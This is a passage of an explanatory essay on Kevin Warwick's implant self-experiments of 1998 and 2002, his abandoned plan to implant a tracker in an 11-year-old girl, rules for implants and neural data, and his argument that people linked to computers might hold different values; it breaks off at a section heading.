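# Kevin Warwick on the ethics of human enhancement and implants

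## Warwick's experiments on himself, 1998 and 2002

Kevin Warwick is a British engineer and an emeritus professor of cybernetics, the study of people and machines as parts of one system. He joined the University of Reading in 1988 as head of its cybernetics department. While working there, he had two electronic devices implanted in his left arm, a radio tag in 1998 and, in 2002, a set of electrodes that connected a nerve to a computer. He had no medical need for either. He then wrote about the ethics of such devices for some twenty years, and the two experiments are central to his paper *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* (2003).

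Warwick's interest began with an operation on his father. In an oral history interview, Archives of IT's *Professor Kevin Warwick* (2019), he recalled that his father's agoraphobia was so severe that he could not leave a room, and that surgeons cured it by removing a small part of his brain when Warwick was about eight. Warwick concluded that small changes to the body can make large changes to the person.

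### Implants, cyborgs, therapy and enhancement

An implant is a device that sits inside the body. Most implants are therapeutic, meaning that they restore or replace a function that illness or injury has impaired. For example, a cochlear implant stimulates the hearing nerve of a deaf person, and deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses through electrodes in the brain to treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Enhancement instead gives a person abilities beyond the human norm.

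The same device can serve as both therapy and enhancement. In *Superhuman Enhancements via Implants* (2020), Warwick describes Neil Harbisson, a colour-blind artist with a camera fixed to his skull that turns colours into vibrations. The device began as a replacement for missing colour vision, but Harbisson learned to tell apart up to 360 hues, which Warwick counts as an ability beyond the norm.

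A cyborg is part human and part machine, but people disagree about how much machine it takes. Warwick said on Futures Podcast's *Cyborg Experiments w/ Prof. Kevin Warwick* that a cyborg must have technology that is more or less permanently in the body and adds abilities, which excludes cyclists, people with glasses and people with an artificial leg. Elsewhere he reserves the word for people whose brain or nervous system is directly linked to the technology. His first implant did not meet this stricter definition because it was not connected to his nervous system, but he was already calling himself a cyborg in 1998.

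### The radio tag of 1998

By the mid-1990s the Reading team was using smart cards to track people from door to door in its building and study habits such as when someone went for coffee. The researchers began to argue about putting the technology inside a person. They chose an RFID tag, a small radio tag without a battery, in a glass tube about 2.5 cm long. Texas Instruments had made it to identify computers.

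The tag drew its power from a radio signal sent out by an antenna in a doorway. A coil of wire in the tube turned some of that signal into electric current, which ran a chip just long enough to send back an identifying number. When a computer matched the number to Warwick, lights came on, the door of his laboratory opened, and a voice at the entrance greeted him by name. The computer also had his location, which is the start of a privacy problem. Warwick chose his arm for the implant so that, if a doorway failed to detect him, he could wave the arm about until it did.

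Warwick's family doctor, George Boulos, put the tag in on 24 August 1998 and took it out nine or ten days later. Warwick told Archives of IT that a tag exploded when the team first tried to sterilise it by boiling, and that Boulos then suggested an oven. The glass was so brittle that another tag later broke when Warwick dropped it from sitting height. A friendly slap on the arm could have left splinters of glass and circuitry under his skin.

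There had been talk of giving the implant to a research assistant instead, partly with the media in mind, but Warwick decided that he had to take it himself since it might go wrong. That was the right decision, because a head of department can hardly be sure that a junior colleague feels free to refuse.

The benefit of taking this risk is harder to identify. The Christian Science Monitor's *Microchip Under His Skin* pointed out at the time that a smart card in Warwick's jacket pocket would have had the same effects. *Socio-technical context for insertable devices* notes that the electronics were not new, but it also treats the experiment as the beginning of an important inquiry into non-medical devices in the body. The benefit lay in the demonstration and in whatever Warwick could report about living with the tag.

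### The operation of 2002

The second experiment involved a full surgical operation. It began at 8.30 am on 14 March 2002 at the Radcliffe Infirmary in Oxford and lasted around two hours, according to the University of Reading's *Implant to help research into treatment of spinal injuries* (2002). The neurosurgeon Peter Teddy led the team, with Amjad Shad assisting.

The device was a microelectrode array, a 4 mm square of 100 spikes that can record from nerve cells and stimulate them. Warwick calls it the BrainGate; it is also known as the Utah array. The surgeons made a 4 cm cut near the wrist and used air pressure to fire the array into the median nerve, which carries movement signals to the hand and sensation from it. The bundle of nerve fibres was about 4 mm across, so the 1.5 mm spikes reached well into it. The surgeons then made a 2 cm cut 16 cm further up the arm, tunnelled between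 the two cuts, and ran wires under the skin and out through it to a connector pad.

Discover magazine reported 22 wires for the 100 spikes, so the experiment used only a fraction of the array. The electronics stayed outside the body because the team could not make them smaller than a cigarette packet, and Ali Jamous, a surgeon advising the project, refused to implant anything that size. The array remained in place for 96 days.

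### What the array could do

Before the implant could carry information into the nerve, Warwick had to learn to notice the pulses of current it delivered. For about two hours each day, he sat blindfolded in the laboratory and listened for clicks. Only some clicks came with a pulse, and he said whether there had been one. After one week he detected 70% of the pulses, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After two weeks he detected all of them.

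His 2020 account does not give the number of clicks in a test, so it is hard to judge how much the first figure shows. Someone guessing would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time, but at least seventy out of a hundred only about once in 25,000 attempts. The perfect score a week later is more persuasive, given the many hours of testing behind it.

The team then put ultrasonic sensors on a baseball cap and used them to control the pulses, which came faster as an object got nearer. Warwick writes in *Superhuman Enhancements via Implants* that his brain made sense of this at once, and that he was frightened when a colleague moved a board quickly towards him, because he could tell that something was approaching but not what it was. Otto (2008), drawing on Warwick's memoir *I, Cyborg*, writes in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe* that Warwick needed six weeks of practice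 to find his way around the laboratory. Both accounts can be true, because noticing that something is near is simpler than steering past it.

The array also sent signals outwards, so Warwick could drive a wheelchair by opening and closing his hand to choose commands from a menu. He then controlled a robot hand in Reading over the internet from Columbia University in New York. The array picked up the nerve signals for his hand movements, and the robot hand copied the movements a fraction of a second later. Sensors in its fingertips sent pulses back into his nerve, faster as the grip tightened, and he could hold an object without crushing it even when he looked away from the video link. This demonstration, by one man and reported largely by himself, established that a crude loop of command and touch can run through a nerve implant across an ocean.

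### The link with Irena Warwick

The last experiment, on 10 June 2002, connected his nervous system to that of his wife, Irena. Observers stood around each of them, and the couple could not see each other. When she closed her hand, he felt a pulse and shouted "Yes". They then switched roles, and Warwick reports complete success in both directions. Otto compares the result to rudimentary Morse code, which is fair because each could tell from a pulse that the other had moved a hand, but not what the other was thinking or feeling.

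Accounts differ on what was done to her arm. Otto writes that she had an array implanted. Guinness World Records' *First electronic communication between human nervous systems* reports that surgeons added a second, simpler implant, and *Human enhancement through the lens of experimental and speculative neurotechnologies* describes a chip in her nervous system. Warwick's 2020 paper describes microneurography, in which two very thin needles go through the skin into the nerve, and in 2019 he said that Boulos, the family doctor, had pushed in two electrodes. Discover's reporter, who described the scene in the laboratory, mentions three wires through needle-sized holes above her wrist, in a set-up meant to last the afternoon.

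The account involving needles is much more likely. Those closest to the event describe something small and temporary, and the other story has an obvious origin in a Taipei Times (2001) report of a plan to put silicon chips about 5 cm long into both husband and wife.

The difference matters ethically because needles inserted for an afternoon carry far less risk than an implanted array, and researchers use them on healthy people. In *Microneurography as a tool to develop decoding algorithms*, six healthy volunteers had an electrode a quarter of a millimetre thick inserted into the median nerve. In that study, however, a neurologist guided the electrode by ultrasound, an ethics committee had approved the procedure, and each volunteer had signed a consent form.

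Otto reports from *I, Cyborg* that Irena Warwick was in pain during the experiment while her husband described his own sensations as delicious. Collins, a reporter for the *New Zealand Herald*, wrote that his signal felt to Irena like a bolt of lightning running down her palm. Pain does not cancel consent if a person expected it and could have stopped. Irena had volunteered for a reason of her own. Her husband recounted in Times Higher Education's *The latest in silicon implants* that she told him she wanted to be the first to read his thoughts if people were going to read each other's.

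But that reason is a weak basis for informed consent, because no electrode in an arm nerve could have given her his thoughts. By June 2002 she was also under considerable pressure to go through with it. Newspapers had announced the couple's experiment a year before, the equipment was in her husband's arm, and he regarded this as the high point of the project. A spouse in that position may be entirely willing, but the other spouse will find that very hard to judge, particularly when he is the investigator and cannot feel what she feels. Research can still include spouses, but someone other than the investigator should ask for the consent, and someone else in the room should have the authority to stop the experiment.

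### What a healthy volunteer may agree to

Adults may take risks for research that does not benefit their own health, usually provided that they understand the risks and remain free to withdraw, and that the likely knowledge is worth the risks. Warwick's case is strong on consent but surprisingly weak on whether the likely knowledge was worth the risks.

Warwick knew the operation could injure him. In Times Higher Education's *Don's Diary* (2002), he wrote that he did not need it and that it could permanently damage his left hand. He is right-handed, and he had chosen an arm nerve as [a little safer than the brain]. On Futures Podcast he said that a surgeon took him aside about three days beforehand and warned that he would lose the use of the hand if the operation went wrong. No one could tell him how likely that was, because the team had only animal work to go on. Warwick speaks of chicken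 nerves, though the study he cites for this in 2020 concerns a cat. The surgeons practised by firing arrays into supermarket meat.

They also did not know how to remove the array. In practice removals they typically broke about fifty of its hundred spikes, and they solved the problem only while the array was in Warwick's arm. For part of those 96 days he could stop the experiments, but having the array removed risked leaving fragments in his nerve, so a right to withdraw meant little. Three days' notice was also short for a project that had cost well over £500,000 and had a BBC crew ready to film. Warwick told the surgeon that they had got ready for this, so of course he wanted it.

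The technology companies Computer Associates, Tumbleweed Communications, Fujitsu and Nortel Networks paid for at least part of the implant work. DW reported in *The Weird Metamorphosis of Kevin Warwick, World's First Cyborg* (2002) that the British and European governments were underwriting the project. In his 2020 funding statement, Warwick named only the companies as backers, but wrote that they paid for the work "in part", so there may also have been public money.

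Warwick said on the podcast that he went through "all the appropriate channels" for approval, but did not name them. Consultants carried out the operation in a public hospital and the university announced it eight days later, so it was hardly secret. But Warwick also told Archives of IT that to obtain the arrays he had to sign a note that the team would not use them for human studies. This is troubling, because his consent to the risk could not release him from that promise. Today's practice is more explicit. UCLH (2025), a London hospital trust, says that the medicines regulator, the national health research authorities and a research ethics committee approved its trial of a brain implant made by Neuralink.

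Surgeons need their own justification for cutting into a healthy arm. In Warwick's case it was medical research. The National Spinal Injuries Centre was a partner, and Warwick's diary gives help for spinal injuries as a key aim, though it also lists extra senses and the recording of emotions. The therapeutic purpose was real, but it also allowed an enhancement experiment that surgeons might not otherwise have agreed to perform. In Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, Charles Higgins, a neurobiologist at the University of Arizona, said that without a compelling medical reason Warwick might struggle to find a doctor for the brain implant he hoped to have.

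### Attachment to the device

Bodily integrity usually means a person's claim not to have others interfere with their body. Warwick's reports complicate this idea because they suggest that removing a device can also feel like interference. He told Times Higher Education that with the 1998 tag in his arm, he felt coupled to the computer like a Siamese twin, linked to it but still a separate being. When the tag came out, he felt he was losing a friend. Writing about the New York experiment, he called the robot in Reading "my" hand.

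These are one enthusiast's impressions, the first of them after little more than a week. They are interesting mainly because the tag was not connected to his nerves and gave him no sensation. His attachment must have come from the way the building responded to him, and carrying the tag on a card in his pocket might have produced some of it. If so, attachment alone cannot show that a device has become part of the body.

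It can still make removal harmful, and research protocols do require removal. In *Sensory- and Action-Oriented Embodiment of Neurally-Interfaced Robotic Hand Prostheses*, a study with a woman who had lost a hand, the team removed the electrodes from her arm after 75 days because the formal approval required it. Researchers ought to tell a volunteer before the operation that she may not want to give the device back.

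### Was it worth doing?

Several critics doubted the scientific value of Warwick's experiments. The anthropologist Daniela Cerqui, who followed his work, told Scientific American that she had met engineers who did not regard it as real science. Idiolect's *"I, cyborg" Kevin Warwick*, a review of one of his lectures, called his scientific contribution minimal. The reviewer argued that electrodes on the skin would have recorded the signals equally well, and complained that Warwick offered no tests of nerve damage in his hand. The reviewer also objected that the work had not passed peer review, a complaint that no longer applied once the results appeared in the *Archives of Neurology* in 2003.

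The point about the skin is stronger for the wheelchair and the robot hand, which needed little more than a signal distinguishing an open hand from a closed one. It is weaker for the question of whether an array could stay in a human nerve for three months, deliver sensations the person could learn to interpret, and then be removed, because answering that required an implant.

Doctors have since put arrays of this kind to medical use. In *Restoration of motor control and proprioceptive and cutaneous sensation in humans*, people who had lost a hand received two arrays each, in the median and ulnar nerves of the arm, and used them to move a virtual hand and feel sensations from the missing hand. *Gesture encoding in human left precentral gyrus neuronal ensembles* reports on two paralysed men with arrays in the part of the brain that controls the hand.

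This later work vindicates the array, developed by a group in Utah, more than it vindicates Warwick. Crediting him would require evidence that the later teams relied on his results or would have moved more slowly without them, and their use of the same hardware does not show that. His experiment offered early evidence that a person could tolerate the array in an arm nerve and make some use of it. That result was modest, but probably enough to justify the risk to his hand, which he was eager to take. The distance sense and the link with his wife did much less for patients, and he built most of his case for enhancement on those two.

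## The plan to implant a tracking device in a child, and rules for implants

Less than three months after linking his nervous system to his wife's, Warwick was planning to implant a tracking device in an 11-year-old girl so that her parents could find her if someone abducted her. British newspapers reported the plan on 3 September 2002, about a month after the murders of two ten-year-old girls from Soham in Cambridgeshire. The operation never took place, although some later writing on implants says the girl received the device. Midgley (2007) reported in *In the wake of the disappearance of Madeleine McCann* that she had backed out.

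### What Warwick proposed

*Girl to get tracker implant to ease parents' fears* (Wilson, 2002) reported that a doctor was to insert a chip into the girl's arm under local anaesthetic within a few months. The chip would send a signal over a mobile phone network to a computer, which would show her position on a map. *Dr Cyborg to track UK child* (Mail & Guardian, 2002) added that the chip would be two to three centimetres long and cost about $30, and that the parents of at least six other children had approached Warwick.

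Although the operation might happen by Christmas, Warwick had not decided whether to use the phone network or satellite positioning, whether the chip should transmit all the time or stay dormant until an emergency, or how to recharge its battery. Its place in the body was also undecided; The Kurzweil Library's *Parents look to microchip children* (2002) mentions the arm or the stomach.

Warwick accepted that nothing would prevent abductions, but thought the device would at least give parents a chance of finding their child alive. He called for an urgent government debate and believed that ministers should consider implants for all children.

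Americans could already buy watches that did a similar job, but Warwick had a reason for putting the tracker inside the body, since an abductor could take a watch off and throw it away. Thomas Jones wrote in the London Review of Books' *Short Cuts* that Warwick had made no good case for implanting machinery at all. That is fair for the 1998 tag, which would have worked equally well on a card. The tracker is different because its main advantage was being hard to remove, though this was also a drawback, as the girl would have found it just as hard to remove.

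### Whether it could have worked

The 1998 tag worked only near an antenna that powered it. A device that could locate a child anywhere in the country would have to transmit over long distances, which requires a battery. Out-Law's *Girl to be chipped with tracking device* quoted the technology site The Register as saying that such an invisible device plainly did not exist, and that it would make Warwick a fortune if it did.

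The Register was right. Five years later, Midgley described a tracker from a Newcastle company that combined satellite positioning with a mobile phone. It was about the size of a small Nokia phone and cost £400 to £500, and Royal Mail used it to follow mailbags. Warwick had promised a device an inch long, and Community Care's *Tracking device implant criticised* gave its price as around £20. In 2007 he said recharging still needed work, and suggested that a child might hold an arm up to a charger once a year. Fourteen years after he had expected to fit an implant within months, Warwick wrote in *Transhumanism* (2016) that implants for tracking people were "still at the research stage".

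A dormant chip would use less power, but it would still have to detect the signal that wakes it, and it could respond only where there was phone coverage. Someone would also have to notice that the child was missing. Kidscape, a charity that works to protect children from bullying and sexual abuse, warned that the device might not locate a child until it was too late.

Warwick also said that an abductor would not know about the implant. That was unlikely, because the girl's story was in the national newspapers, and it would be impossible if every child had one. Out-Law, discussing a scheme to chip children in Mexico, asked whether a kidnapper would hesitate to search for the chip and cut it out. Wider use of the device would make it more likely that a child would be hurt this way.

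### Who objected, and why the plan ended

Several children's charities opposed the plan. Tink Palmer of Barnardo's called it ill-considered, asked about its psychological effect on the girl, and warned that paedophiles might trace her by tapping into the signal. That risk depends on the design, since a chip that transmits all day exposes a child far more than a dormant one. The Children's Society said the procedure avoided the real issue of bringing children up in a safe environment.

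The NSPCC, another children's charity, made the most damaging point. Its spokesman, quoted by Wilson, pointed out that very few children are abducted and that the great majority of abuse takes place at home. Under Warwick's plan, parents would have the right to activate the device, so an abusive parent could use it to find a child who had run away.

Warwick conceded that some parents might abuse the system or overreact when a child was late home. He suggested that in future perhaps only the police would be allowed to switch it on. This would have been a sensible safeguard, but he raised it for debate and was ready to implant the first child without it.

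Warwick told Midgley that the backlash had forced him to step back from the plan, and that a scientist has to listen to ethical concerns. Midgley's article also reports that the girl withdrew because of intense media interest. Both explanations are plausible, though neither includes the fact that there was no working device to implant. Warwick had not given up on the idea, and said in the same interview that chip implants could be available nationally fairly soon if the public wanted them and child-safety groups supported them.

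### Consent on a child's behalf

Parents can usually consent for a child who is too young to decide, if they act in the child's interests. They may accept a small risk to guard against a rare disaster, as they do with vaccination. The question is whether the tracker offered enough protection to justify an operation.

Michelle Elliot, the director of Kidscape, told Midgley that strangers abducted and killed between five and seven children a year in Britain, out of 11 million. At that rate the risk over an eighteen-year childhood is about one in 100,000. Surgeons would therefore have to implant trackers in roughly 100,000 children to reach one of these victims, and the tracker would then have to work in time. If only one operation in a thousand caused an infection or had to be repeated, a hundred children would suffer for each one who might be saved. The benefit would be somewhat wider if it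 included abductions that do not end in death, which are more common. But there was no evidence that Warwick's tracker worked, and a vaccine would need such evidence before parents were asked to accept its risks.

Warwick saw no serious health implications and compared the device, in its silicone capsule, to a cochlear implant. The comparison may be reasonable for the materials, but it fails for the benefit, because a deaf child uses a cochlear implant every day and almost no child with a tracker would ever need it.

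In September 2002, Techdirt's *Chipping A Child Is Assault* reported that a British electronics expert was trying to stop the operation. He argued that it had no medical value and that the girl could not properly consent. Parents already agree to procedures with no medical value, such as ear piercing, so calling the operation assault goes too far without more argument. Unlike the implant, though, an earring is easy to remove and does not track its wearer.

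The girl had agreed to the implant. She told reporters that she would feel much safer knowing that her parents could find her, and that the professor had said the chip would not hurt. Her agreement mattered, and her parents cared enough about understanding to say that her seven-year-old sister would have to wait until she was older. But the girl had agreed to a device that would let her parents find her, and Warwick did not have one. Her consent was therefore not informed, and neither would an adult's have been under the same false belief.

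She then changed her mind before anyone had operated. If the device had already been in her arm, she would have needed a second operation to remove it, and probably her parents' agreement. She would also have become an adult with a tracker that other people had chosen for her. As a teenager, she might have been able to opt out by skipping the battery's yearly recharge, but only if her parents did not insist on it. A defensible plan would have given her the right to have the device removed on request at any age, and ended her parents' access when she became an adult. Neither provision appears in the reports.

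Elliot also worried that a child who relies on a parent to find her may not learn what to do when she is lost, such as going into a shop. This objection also applies to phones and wristbands, though Elliot was more sympathetic to those. The problem is worse with an implant because the child cannot leave it at home.

### What one willing professor can show

In his 2003 article, Warwick reported that he was not worried about a computer tracking him during the 1998 experiment. There is no reason to doubt him, since the computer was in his own department and tracked him for his own convenience, for little more than a week. He could have stayed at home whenever he wanted privacy.

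Warwick's experience shows that being tracked need not feel oppressive to someone who controls the tracking, but it is very little evidence of how tracking affects people who don't control it. An employee has to worry about what her manager will do with a record of her movements and what will happen if she refuses to be tracked. A prisoner may have to choose between an implant and a longer stay in prison. A child may not be able to refuse. To learn how tracking affects such people, Warwick would have needed volunteers with less power than a head of department, and a way for them to complain safely.

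Nearly everyone now carries a phone that reveals their location, but a tracking implant is harder to escape. Bioethics Today's *Human Chipping* points out that people can switch off a phone or leave it at home, and don't need surgery to get rid of it. These differences matter most when someone else wants the tracking to continue.

Employers have already tried implants, though mostly simple RFID tags that cannot track a person across a city. In 2017 Three Square Market, a technology company in Wisconsin, offered them to its staff for opening doors and buying snacks, and several dozen accepted. The scheme was voluntary, but employees may feel pressure to accept an offer from their employer. An employer can also use the tags to record who went through a door and when.

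### Warwick on rules for implants

Warwick has written very little about the rules that should govern implants, though he has written a great deal about the ethical questions they raise. In a July 2007 lecture, Warwick (2007) said that people kept asking him whether to use the technology to locate abducted children or old people with dementia. He said he was keeping a "technological low profile" on that question, and he proposed no rules.

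In *Future Issues with Robots and Cyborgs*, from the journal's 2010 volume, Warwick (2011) aims to open up possibilities rather than reach conclusions about the technologies. The issue's guest editor, Gunnarsdóttir, explains in *The convergence of the physical, mental and virtual* that the journal invited experts to comment because Warwick wrote as an experimenter, not an ethicist. She also notes that he suggested implanting chips in children or people with dementia for their safety. Leaving ethics to others is reasonable for an engineer, but less so when he also recommends a use for the device.

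One of those experts, Juliet Lodge, replied to Warwick by name. In Gunnarsdóttir's summary, Lodge points out that a chip protects nobody unless some person or machine responds to the warning. In *Kevin Warwick's Experiment 1*, Lodge (2011) also warns that data in an RFID implant could be used to identify certain kinds of people and kill them. This is an extreme case, but because a tracker that is harmless under one government would still be in people's arms under the next, it supports her more general claim that safe use depends on accountable government and the rule of law.

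In February 2011 Warwick spoke at the British Museum with the anthropologist Daniela Cerqui. BioCentre's *Becoming Bionic*, an account by the anthropologist Aaron Parkhurst, records that Warwick brought up the abandoned plan to give the girl an implant. In the account, Parkhurst himself calls for responsible regulation and describes Warwick's attitude to technological inquiry as somewhat laissez-faire.

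Warwick came closest to stating a principle in 2016, when he wrote that tracking would have to offer a potential gain to the person being tracked, especially one that could save or greatly improve their life. This is a good start because it rules out tracking people purely for an employer's convenience. But it leaves open who decides what counts as a gain, and the girl's parents would certainly have said that their plan met this condition. In May 2020, according to the University of Reading's *Big Brother is already watching you* (2020), he argued for embracing existing tracking technology to fight COVID-19.

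### What others have proposed

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the European Commission, went much further in its Opinion 20 of March 2005. The Register's *EU fusses over cyberhumans* (2005) reported the group's call for regulation and its warning that networked implants could serve "social surveillance or manipulation". The opinion specifically covers tracking vulnerable children. The group would permit surveillance implants only if legislators find an urgent and justified need and no less intrusive method is available, and it does not favour them even then. Warwick's plan would have failed this test, because no legislature had approved it and parents could instead buy a device for the child to wear.

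Opinion 20 also limits enhancement to implants that bring people into the normal range or improve their health, which rules out an extra sense like the one Warwick gave himself in 2002. That seems too strict for a consenting adult, who is mainly putting himself at risk. However, the opinion is only advisory.

Ellen McGee and Gerald Maguire, in *Becoming Borg to Become Immortal* (2007), urged governments to write rules for brain implants before the devices become widespread. They argued that brain implants could change people more than genetic technologies could, but had received far less official scrutiny. The plan to implant a tracker in a child supports their point about timing, because public anger stopped it and the public may not notice the next such plan.

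Roger Clarke (2011), an Australian specialist in privacy and technology, asked what legal rights people with implants should have. He cited Warwick's 2003 article for the questions at its end but did not criticise it. He distinguished implants that people choose from those that others impose on them, openly or in secret, and said that valid consent must be informed and freely given. He had found no reliable report of anyone being forced to have a chip. His main worries were covert implants and implants accepted "under the pretence of choice". He also wanted attention paid to unfair discrimination and to a right to disconnect, a right that would have mattered to the girl as she grew up.

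Gunnarsdóttir (2012), in *Response to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics consultation on neurotechnology*, makes a similar objection to relying on consent alone. She draws on the bioethicist Ruth Chadwick, who calls an account of autonomy "thin" if people merely accept or reject a technology on the information they are given. Advice, encouragement and pressure from peers also shape people's choices. A signed form is therefore weak evidence of consent to a workplace implant unless staff can refuse without losing anything.

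### Laws on chipping and neural data

Some American states have banned compulsory microchip implants, including Wisconsin in 2006 and North Dakota and California in 2007. California's law treats making a job or promotion depend on an implant as compulsion. But it leaves the existing rights of parents and children unchanged, so it might not have stopped a plan that both the girl and her parents supported.

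Bioethics Today reports that the American Medical Association's 2007 opinion allows chips in patient care with informed consent and strong privacy protection. The opinion does not oppose non-medical uses and encourages physicians to research them. Clarke notes that when the US Food and Drug Administration cleared an implantable chip in 2004, many reports wrongly treated the clearance as legal and even moral approval for chipping people.

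UNESCO's member states adopted the newest rules, the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, in November 2025. It advises against using neurotechnology in children and young people for non-therapeutic purposes, which would include enhancement, and warns employers against using it to monitor productivity. The recommendation does not bind governments, but its position on children is much clearer than anything Warwick has written on the subject.

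Several American states now also protect neural data, meaning information measured from a person's nervous system. Colorado passed its law in 2024, California's took effect in January 2025 and Connecticut's in July 2026. The Colorado and California laws cover data from nerves outside the brain, such as the one in Warwick's arm, while Connecticut's covers only data from the central nervous system. California's law protects employees, but the other two exclude people acting as employees. All three govern what companies do with the data, not who may have an implant or whether it may enhance a healthy person.

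These rules would apply far better to an experiment like Warwick's in 2002 than to his plan for the girl. A tracker in the arm does not read nerve signals, so it produces no neural data. General privacy law covers location data, but it was not written to address whether a parent may have a transmitter implanted in a child. Legislators could close this gap by banning tracking implants in children unless there is a medical need.

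Rules for implants also need to protect prisoners. Courts in New Mexico approved electronic anklets in 1983, and Clarke describes how their use elsewhere spread to people on parole and even those awaiting trial, partly because they save the state money. In 2025, Al-Habaibeh discussed a report that technology firms had suggested putting trackers under the skin of convicted criminals. Unlike an anklet, an implant requires another operation to remove when the sentence ends. A prisoner who accepts one in return for early release has also not chosen it freely.

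## The argument that linked brains would hold different values

A tracker leaves its wearer's thinking alone. A computer joined to the nervous system might not, and Warwick argues that people with such a link could come to hold different values from everyone else. He made the case in *Cyborg morals, cyborg values, cyborg ethics* and returned to it in two papers of 2016. The argument has four steps:

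1. A direct link between the nervous system and a computer gives a person's thought a different basis, part human and part machine.
2. A person's values depend on the basis of their thought.
3. If the computer is on a network, the person also loses some autonomy.
4. People with such a link therefore need not share human morals, and may act against the interests of humanity.

Warwick often puts the conclusion as a question. In *Transhumanism*, for example, he asks whether such people could still hold to traditional human morals. He is much surer in *Homo Technologicus* (2016), where he asks whether they would act in the best interests of ordinary humans and says the answer "is clear", by which he means that they would not.

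In *The Relation Between Human Ethics and Cyborg Ethics*, Anne Gerdes criticises Warwick for raising dilemmas, such as a clash between free will and computer control of thoughts, without a framework for dealing with them. The criticism is fair, because Warwick mostly asserts the steps of his argument without giving reasons for them.

### Four ways of joining people to technology

*Homo Technologicus* sorts people by where their technology is and what it is for.

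| Case | Where the technology is | Example from Warwick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside the body | A fighter pilot's helmet with voice-controlled firing |
| 2 | Inside the body, but not linked to the brain or nerves | The RFID implant he received in 1998 |
| 3 | Linked to the brain or nerves, for therapy | Deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease |
| 4 | Linked to the brain or nerves, for enhancement | The microelectrode array he received in 2002 |

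Warwick counts only people in case 4 as Homo technologicus, because a direct link to the nervous system can change the person. In his view, glasses, hip replacements and RFID implants may change what people can do but do not change their consciousness. He accepts that therapeutic links also reach the brain, but says they do not normally raise a problem.

This is an odd place to draw the line, because therapy and enhancement can use the same device. Warwick admits that a change of software could easily turn one into the other. His example is deep brain stimulation, which treats depression by giving the patient positive feelings. The computer could instead be set to produce positive feelings in some circumstances and negative ones in others, and it would then be steering the patient. Barfield and Williams (2017), in *Cyborgs and Enhancement Technology*, restate Warwick's four cases and agree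 that rewriting the software may be enough to turn therapy into enhancement.

If so, the patient's brain is just as open to the computer before the rewrite as after it. The ethical problem begins with the operation, when someone has to decide who may change the software. In *The disappearing human–machine divide*, Warwick (2013) had already written that deep brain stimulators can cause distinct emotional changes and lasting mental side effects, even when they are used to treat a disease. That is hard to reconcile with his later view that the ethical problem lies only in enhancement.

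Some patients move from therapy to enhancement without any new software. Warwick also pointed out in 2013 that a paralysed person who moves a cursor by thought alone is doing something no healthy person can do.

The word "species" is also a poor fit, because patients could become members of Homo technologicus through a software update, and Warwick stopped being one when surgeons removed his array. He can still use the name, but it describes people's equipment, and we can't infer their values from it.

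### Whether the link changes the basis of thought

Warwick's own examples suggest that a direct connection to a nerve matters less than he thinks. In case 2, he describes people with small magnets in their fingertips. A coil around the finger makes the magnet vibrate, and the pulses come faster as an ultrasonic sensor gets nearer to an object. In 2002, the array in his own nerve signaled distance in the same way, using pulses of current.

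Both devices used the nerves of the hand to give the brain information about how close something was. The magnet did this by stimulating touch receptors in the skin. Yet Warwick classes the people with magnets as Homo sapiens and himself as a member of a new species.

Warwick also places Neil Harbisson, the colour-blind artist with a camera fixed to his skull, in case 2. This is another difficulty, because OpenMind reports that Harbisson no longer considers himself fully human and that the device has altered his identity. Harbisson's description of himself does not prove what he is, but Warwick can hardly dismiss it when he relies so heavily on his own.

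The first step is more plausible for the devices Warwick hopes for. These would give people rapid arithmetic, quick internet access, memories of events they never lived through, an understanding of more than three dimensions, and communication by thought. Someone whose memories came partly from a machine would think on a different basis. In 2002, however, the equipment gave Warwick a new sense and a way to exchange pulses with his wife, while his own brain did all the thinking. *Neuronal Interface Systems*, a chapter of the book *Cyborg Mind*, expresses scepticism about visions of greatly enhanced cognition.

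Communication by thought also faces an objection of principle. Warwick regards speech as a slow and error-prone way of turning rich brain signals into pressure waves. In *Cyborgs-R-Us*, the philosopher Neil Levy (2004) replies to Warwick that thoughts may be too confused and fragmentary to communicate until a person puts them into something like sentences. The objection has force, since people can start a letter and find that they don't yet know what they mean. If Levy is right, a direct link between two brains would transmit many confused thoughts.

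### The objection that tools already extend the mind

Levy's larger objection comes from Andy Clark, a philosopher who argues that people have always done some of their thinking with things outside their heads. In *Natural Born Cyborgs?*, Clark (2000) gives the example of multiplying 667 by 999 with pen and paper, which lets a person break the problem into small steps, such as 9 times 7, and write down each result. Clark counts the brain, pen and paper as parts of one thinking system. He describes skin and skull as a fortress "built to be breached" and traces the habit of thinking with outside aids back to speech.

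Clark's essay does not mention Warwick, though his 2003 book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* describes the 1998 implant. Levy applies the argument to Warwick directly. Warwick had called himself the world's first cyborg, and Levy replies that he is "out by about 100,000 years". Otto also uses Clark's book to say that Warwick is late by many thousands of years. Levy adds that people absorb tools so easily that they have little reason to implant them. Infra-red binoculars, for example, do the same job as an infra-red implant, and the owner can put them down.

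Warwick replied to Clark in *Homo Technologicus* (2016). He accepts that technology gradually changes the brain, but finds it "somewhat flippant" to conclude that everyone is therefore a cyborg. This is a reasonable objection to how the word "cyborg" is used, since a term that covers everybody does not distinguish people with implants. But it does not answer Clark's argument, which is about whether the boundary of the skin matters.

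Warwick makes a better argument in *Transhumanism*. He grants that existing technology may have altered human morals to some extent, but says an implant is different because "the epicentre of moral and ethical decision making" would no longer be purely human.

Clark could ask why the epicentre has to be inside the skull. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* notes that philosophers still disagree about whether the mind is confined to the brain, but Warwick's point doesn't depend on the answer. A person who reads a message or looks at a calculator can doubt what she sees before she acts on it. An implant that lifts her mood with an electric current changes the person who would do the doubting, which is a reason to be more careful about it than about a notebook.

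This gives Warwick less support than he needs, however. It applies to anything that acts directly on mood or desire, including alcohol, which requires no operation, and deep brain stimulation for depression, which Warwick classes as unproblematic. It does not apply to an ultrasonic sense or a fast calculator.

In *Reinventing Ourselves*, Clark distinguishes tools that people only use from tools that become part of them, and describes an experiment with a monkey that had 320 electrodes in its brain. The monkey learned to move a cursor by thought. When the researchers added a robot arm to the loop, so that the arm's movements drove the cursor, the monkey needed two full days of practice to regain fluent control. The researchers also recorded long-term changes in how its nerve cells responded.

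A link to a machine can therefore reorganise part of a brain, which gives Warwick's first step some support. But the change affected how the monkey controlled an arm, and there is no sign that it altered what the monkey wanted.

### Whether a different brain means different values

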